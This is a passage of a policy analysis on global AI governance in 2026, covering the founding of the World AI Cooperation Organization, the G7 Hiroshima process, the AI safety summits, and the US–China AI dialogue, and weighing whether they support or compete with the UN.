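Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Wang Yi signed for China, and Guterres attended. Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa also signed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization was signed*. Most of the signatories listed in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*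 are African or Asian, and the list includes neither the United States nor any western European country.

Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records their signatures, which brought the total to 37. On 9 November ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun mentioned 38 founding members, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report, so another country had probably signed by then.

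China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said China was the first country to ratify it, and still spoke of preparations to set up WAICO. The agreement was probably not yet in force, since a treaty of this kind normally needs several ratifications.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The ministry doesn't mention a formal link with the UN or say what organs WAICO will have, how members will vote or whether decisions will bind them. Ma had welcomed all countries that were "sincere and willing", and Guo invited more to join, but neither set out the terms of membership.

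RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The RCC is a regional communications body whose members include Russia and several of its neighbours.

### Support for the UN or competition with it

WAICO could help the UN most with capacity building. The Panel and the Dialogue have no dedicated budget, and Guterres said in Geneva that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was tiny compared with private spending on infrastructure. If WAICO paid for training or computing power, it would do work that resolution 78/311 calls for and the UN can't easily afford. That would also fit Jiang and Jiang's reading of "main channel".

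Guterres's presence in Shanghai lent WAICO some legitimacy, but he endorsed it more narrowly than Chinese coverage suggested. According to the UN's machine transcript of his 17 July speech, *Remarks by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on Artificial Intelligence*, he called WAICO the "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. He then said that every nation needs a seat at the table, and that "the table is now being built through the Global Dialogue".

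Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the remark about the seat right after his praise for WAICO and leaves out the sentence about the Dialogue. A reader could easily conclude he meant a seat at WAICO. He was speaking as a guest beside Xi, so his praise is weak evidence that the UN sees no risk of competition.

One reason to think WAICO competes with the UN is that China founded it as an independent body, although the 2023 initiative had supported discussing a new AI governance institution within the UN framework. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, also told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of global AI. He doesn't speak for China, but his country is a founding member, and his ambition for WAICO goes well beyond complementing the UN.

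Technical standards are the most likely source of friction. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, already writes standards for uses of AI such as automated driving. If WAICO's members adopted different ones, developers would have to choose between them or follow both. Jiang and Jiang warn that smaller groups, which can often coordinate faster, may lead some governments to neglect the UN's work on AI or even abandon it. They seem to have Western groups in mind and don't apply the argument to WAICO, but WAICO could have the same effect, because a country with two or three officials working on AI can't follow every forum closely.

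WAICO has barely begun to operate, so it can't have taken much from the UN yet. It looks likely to help with training but to compete with the UN over standards unless its members send draft standards to UN bodies before adopting them. Ma's argument from equal rights gives them a reason to do that, because WAICO's 38 founding members are about a fifth of the UN's membership.

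## How Ma's position compares with the G7, the AI summits and US–China talks

In his known statements on AI, Ma does not name the G7 or the AI summits, though he may have done so elsewhere. Any contrast between his position and theirs is therefore implied. He came closest to naming them in New York on 25 September 2025, when he said that AI governance must not become "the exclusive purview of wealthy nations". The G7 fits that description better than any other group that writes AI rules, and many listeners probably thought of it. But he had just asked for more representation and voice for developing countries, which such a group could offer by admitting more of them.

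Ma may have been tactful because China has signed declarations at several of the AI summits, which would have made it awkward to attack them by name.

### Russia's complaint about the summits

Russia's delegate was much blunter at the Security Council on 24 September 2025. According to the UN's machine transcript, the delegate said that the documents from the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris meetings "do not reflect the views of all stakeholders". Russia also objected to the term "responsible" AI, arguing that a small group of countries would decide which uses qualified. It wanted the UN to coordinate work on AI as a counterweight to such meetings.

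It is unclear which Seoul summit Russia's delegate meant. In 2024 the city hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May, which followed Bletchley, and a summit on the responsible military use of AI, known as REAIM, in September. The delegate described a military summit but used a name closer to the civilian one. If the delegate meant REAIM, the claim that most developing countries were not invited looks doubtful, since more than 90 countries sent representatives and Kenya was a co-host. Guterres had praised the REAIM initiative earlier in the same Council meeting.

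Russia and China also disagreed about the Council's role. Ma had just called it "indispensable", but Russia questioned whether AI in general fell within the Council's mandate. It preferred to discuss cyberattacks and autonomous weapons in specialised UN bodies, some of which are open to every state. Both governments want the UN to lead, but Russia's attack on the summits is poor evidence of views that Ma did not state.

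### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The group began its Hiroshima AI process in May 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, and in October published an eleven-point code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should, among other things, test their systems for risks, watch for misuse after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and help users recognise AI-made content. The code is voluntary and carries no penalties.

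The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, added a reporting system in February 2025. Companies answer a standard set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. About twenty organisations reported in the first round. Readers can compare the answers, but reporting is voluntary, so a company that would compare badly can choose not to take part.

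Japan also set up a "Friends Group" of about fifty governments that support the process, including some in Africa and Asia. They joined after the G7 had written the code. Ma's demand for equal participation in decisions would require the G7 to include them in writing it, however sensible the code is.

The Hiroshima process seems to have lost some political attention in 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report an update to its reporting system in May, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June and did not mention the process in their texts. Companies can keep reporting without the leaders' endorsement, so the omission doesn't show that the process is ending.

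At Évian the leaders spent more time with the companies. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, who discussed regulation and infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. One of the summit's nine declarations covered children's online safety, including commitments on age-appropriate chatbots. According to Tanner and colleagues, the leaders wanted to replace isolated national rules with a compatible framework "among advanced economies". France also invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries, but not China.

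### The AI summits and China's part in them

The host government of each AI summit chooses the guests and leads the drafting. China has signed the main declaration at three of the four summits.

| Summit | Who signed the main texts | China's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Attended and signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Joined the ministers' session but did not sign |
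| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the United States or Britain | Sent a vice premier and signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States | Signed |

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and its signatories promised to work together to understand the risks. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed it, so the meeting was less dominated by rich countries than Russia suggested, though most developing countries were absent.

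On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to work together on testing models before release. A year later, government testing bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share research and methods, again without China. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call China's exclusion unfortunate. China has thus taken part in the general declarations but not in most of the technical work.

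The Seoul summit produced the most specific commitments in the series. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to hold back a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Each company sets its own thresholds, and nobody can force it to respect them. The hosts of the Paris summit shifted the focus to public-interest AI, access and sustainability, and the New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary initiatives.

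The texts became less demanding as the number of signatories grew. The later hosts also cared more about investment and development than about dangerous capabilities, so the increase in signatories may not be the cause. Still, the trend is a reason for caution about Ma's position, because the UN has even more members and usually seeks consensus.

### Britain's plan for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

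The G20 suits such a compact better than the G7 in one respect, since both China and the United States belong to it, along with India, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. But most developing countries would have no seat of their own. The G20 also works by consensus, and the independent checks look like the hardest part to agree on because Washington opposes new AI oversight bodies. China could support the compact and still call the UN the main channel, as it did after signing at Bletchley and Paris.

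### The case for clubs

Clubs such as the G7 can act quickly. The G7 produced a code of conduct about five months after starting the Hiroshima process. After deciding to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, UN members took eleven months to settle the rules for them, and the Panel's first report came almost two years after that decision. The comparison slightly overstates the G7's speed advantage, because a voluntary code is easier to produce than a permanent institution.

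A club can also gather the governments with the most power over AI. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the Panel's report, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Most UN members therefore have few or no frontier developers to regulate. They may also want other things from the talks. In the consultations before the Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. A defender of clubs could fairly argue that a universal forum will spend much of its time on training and access, even if dangerous systems need attention sooner.

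The same figures weaken the case for the G7, which excludes China, the country in second place. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, almost all of China's models are open source, so users can download and modify them without the developer's knowledge. A Chinese company can therefore reach users in G7 countries without following the G7's code.

The presence of companies is a weaker argument for clubs such as the G7 than it used to be, because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026, three months after the lunch at Évian. Xinhua reported that Altman asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier systems. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states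 assess the most advanced models.

Amodei's example shows why membership should depend on the task. A few well-equipped institutes can develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge faster than 193 governments can. A ban on using AI for biological weapons needs far wider support, because the people it is meant to stop could take refuge in a country that hasn't joined.

Legitimacy is harder to measure, but it has practical effects. A government that had no part in writing a rule has less reason to enforce it at home and an easy excuse to ignore it. Ma's demand for equal participation is most persuasive on this point.

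In practice, governments join several forums at once. In June 2026, Kazakhstan, a founding member of WAICO, joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. El Salvador also joined Pax Silica that month, and its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue in July.

Work begun by a smaller group of countries can also reach the UN. The Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 discussion in which some participants saw that report and the panel's own report converging on a shared set of risks.

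### Talks between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have been building an even smaller forum, after an earlier attempt in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say that meeting went badly because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted into politics and trade. Later that year, Xi and President Biden both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

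Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, confirmed the intergovernmental dialogue on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

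Ma visited Washington two months later, on 22 and 23 July. He held consultations with Christopher Landau, the Deputy Secretary of State, and met Ivan Kanapathy of the National Security Council, Elbridge Colby of the Department of War and members of Congress. *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Visits the United States* (2026), the readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, does not mention AI. It says the two sides discussed how to implement the presidents' "important common understandings". The presidents had agreed to the AI dialogue, so Ma may well have discussed it, but the readout is too general to confirm this.

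Economic officials handled the AI talks. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first dialogue on AI had taken place during a round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had worked on a channel for AI incidents in meetings with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's state visit. Neither account mentions Ma.

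Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a channel to communicate about AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

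The two sides differed even on what to call the talks. The White House said both had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. In a Chinese-language statement carried by Sina, China's Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it kept using "artificial intelligence".

In September, Bessent mentioned possible protocols on uncontrollable AI agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). On 10 November, he said he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

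Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The word "major" could exclude smaller operations.

The Chinese account is vaguer. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for human control of AI, but mentions no joint agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions the AI dialogue round due that month.

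The talks have done little to address Ma's complaint about technology barriers. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks so that the two sides can share safety methods without bargaining over them. This may be the best way to keep the talks going, but it would leave one of Ma's main demands to another forum.

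### Whether the talks undercut the UN

Ma's principle of equal participation makes talks between two governments harder to defend than the G7, since they leave out 191 UN members. In June Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries (Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026)). On 15 September Guo said no country or company could find effective solutions alone and called for a framework based on broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

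On 28 September, a reporter suggested to Guo that the US–China dialogue was closer to the American model of governance, and asked whether China had changed its stance and whether the dialogue would be a sufficient global framework. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel and called the talks with Washington "an important pathway". He didn't say how the two would connect. His answer fits the looser meaning of "main channel".

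Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further on 23 October, saying that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He may have meant that the two would prepare proposals for everyone to debate at the UN, or that they would settle the rules themselves and expect others to follow. The second approach would contradict Ma's case. Xinhua's short report doesn't mention the UN, so it is unclear from the report which he meant.

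The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a draft agreed by two powers can become the basis of a wider treaty through the UN. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states secured changes, the General Assembly endorsed the text in June 1968, and most countries eventually joined. But the treaty gave the existing nuclear powers different duties from everyone else, and China, which denounced it as discriminatory, stayed out until 1992. An AI agreement that began the same way might work but still violate the principle of sovereign equality, which Ma puts first.

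A similar handover could happen with AI only if Washington wanted one. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks could eventually grow into a wider institution, but they picture a network of specialist regulators that would itself have no regulatory powers, and they give the UN no role in it.

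Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, Xinhua reported. A shared American and Chinese position on human control could make those negotiations easier, but it could also give both governments a reason to say they have already dealt with the problem.

The US–China talks have probably done the UN little harm so far, because the Trump administration was unlikely to accept UN rules on AI anyway. They would do more harm if China began waiting for Washington's agreement before bringing proposals to the UN. The incident channel is the most promising link between the talks and the UN. To use it, American and Chinese officials will need some shared idea of what counts as a serious incident. If they publish it, other governments could learn from it and UN bodies could use it in working towards a common definition.
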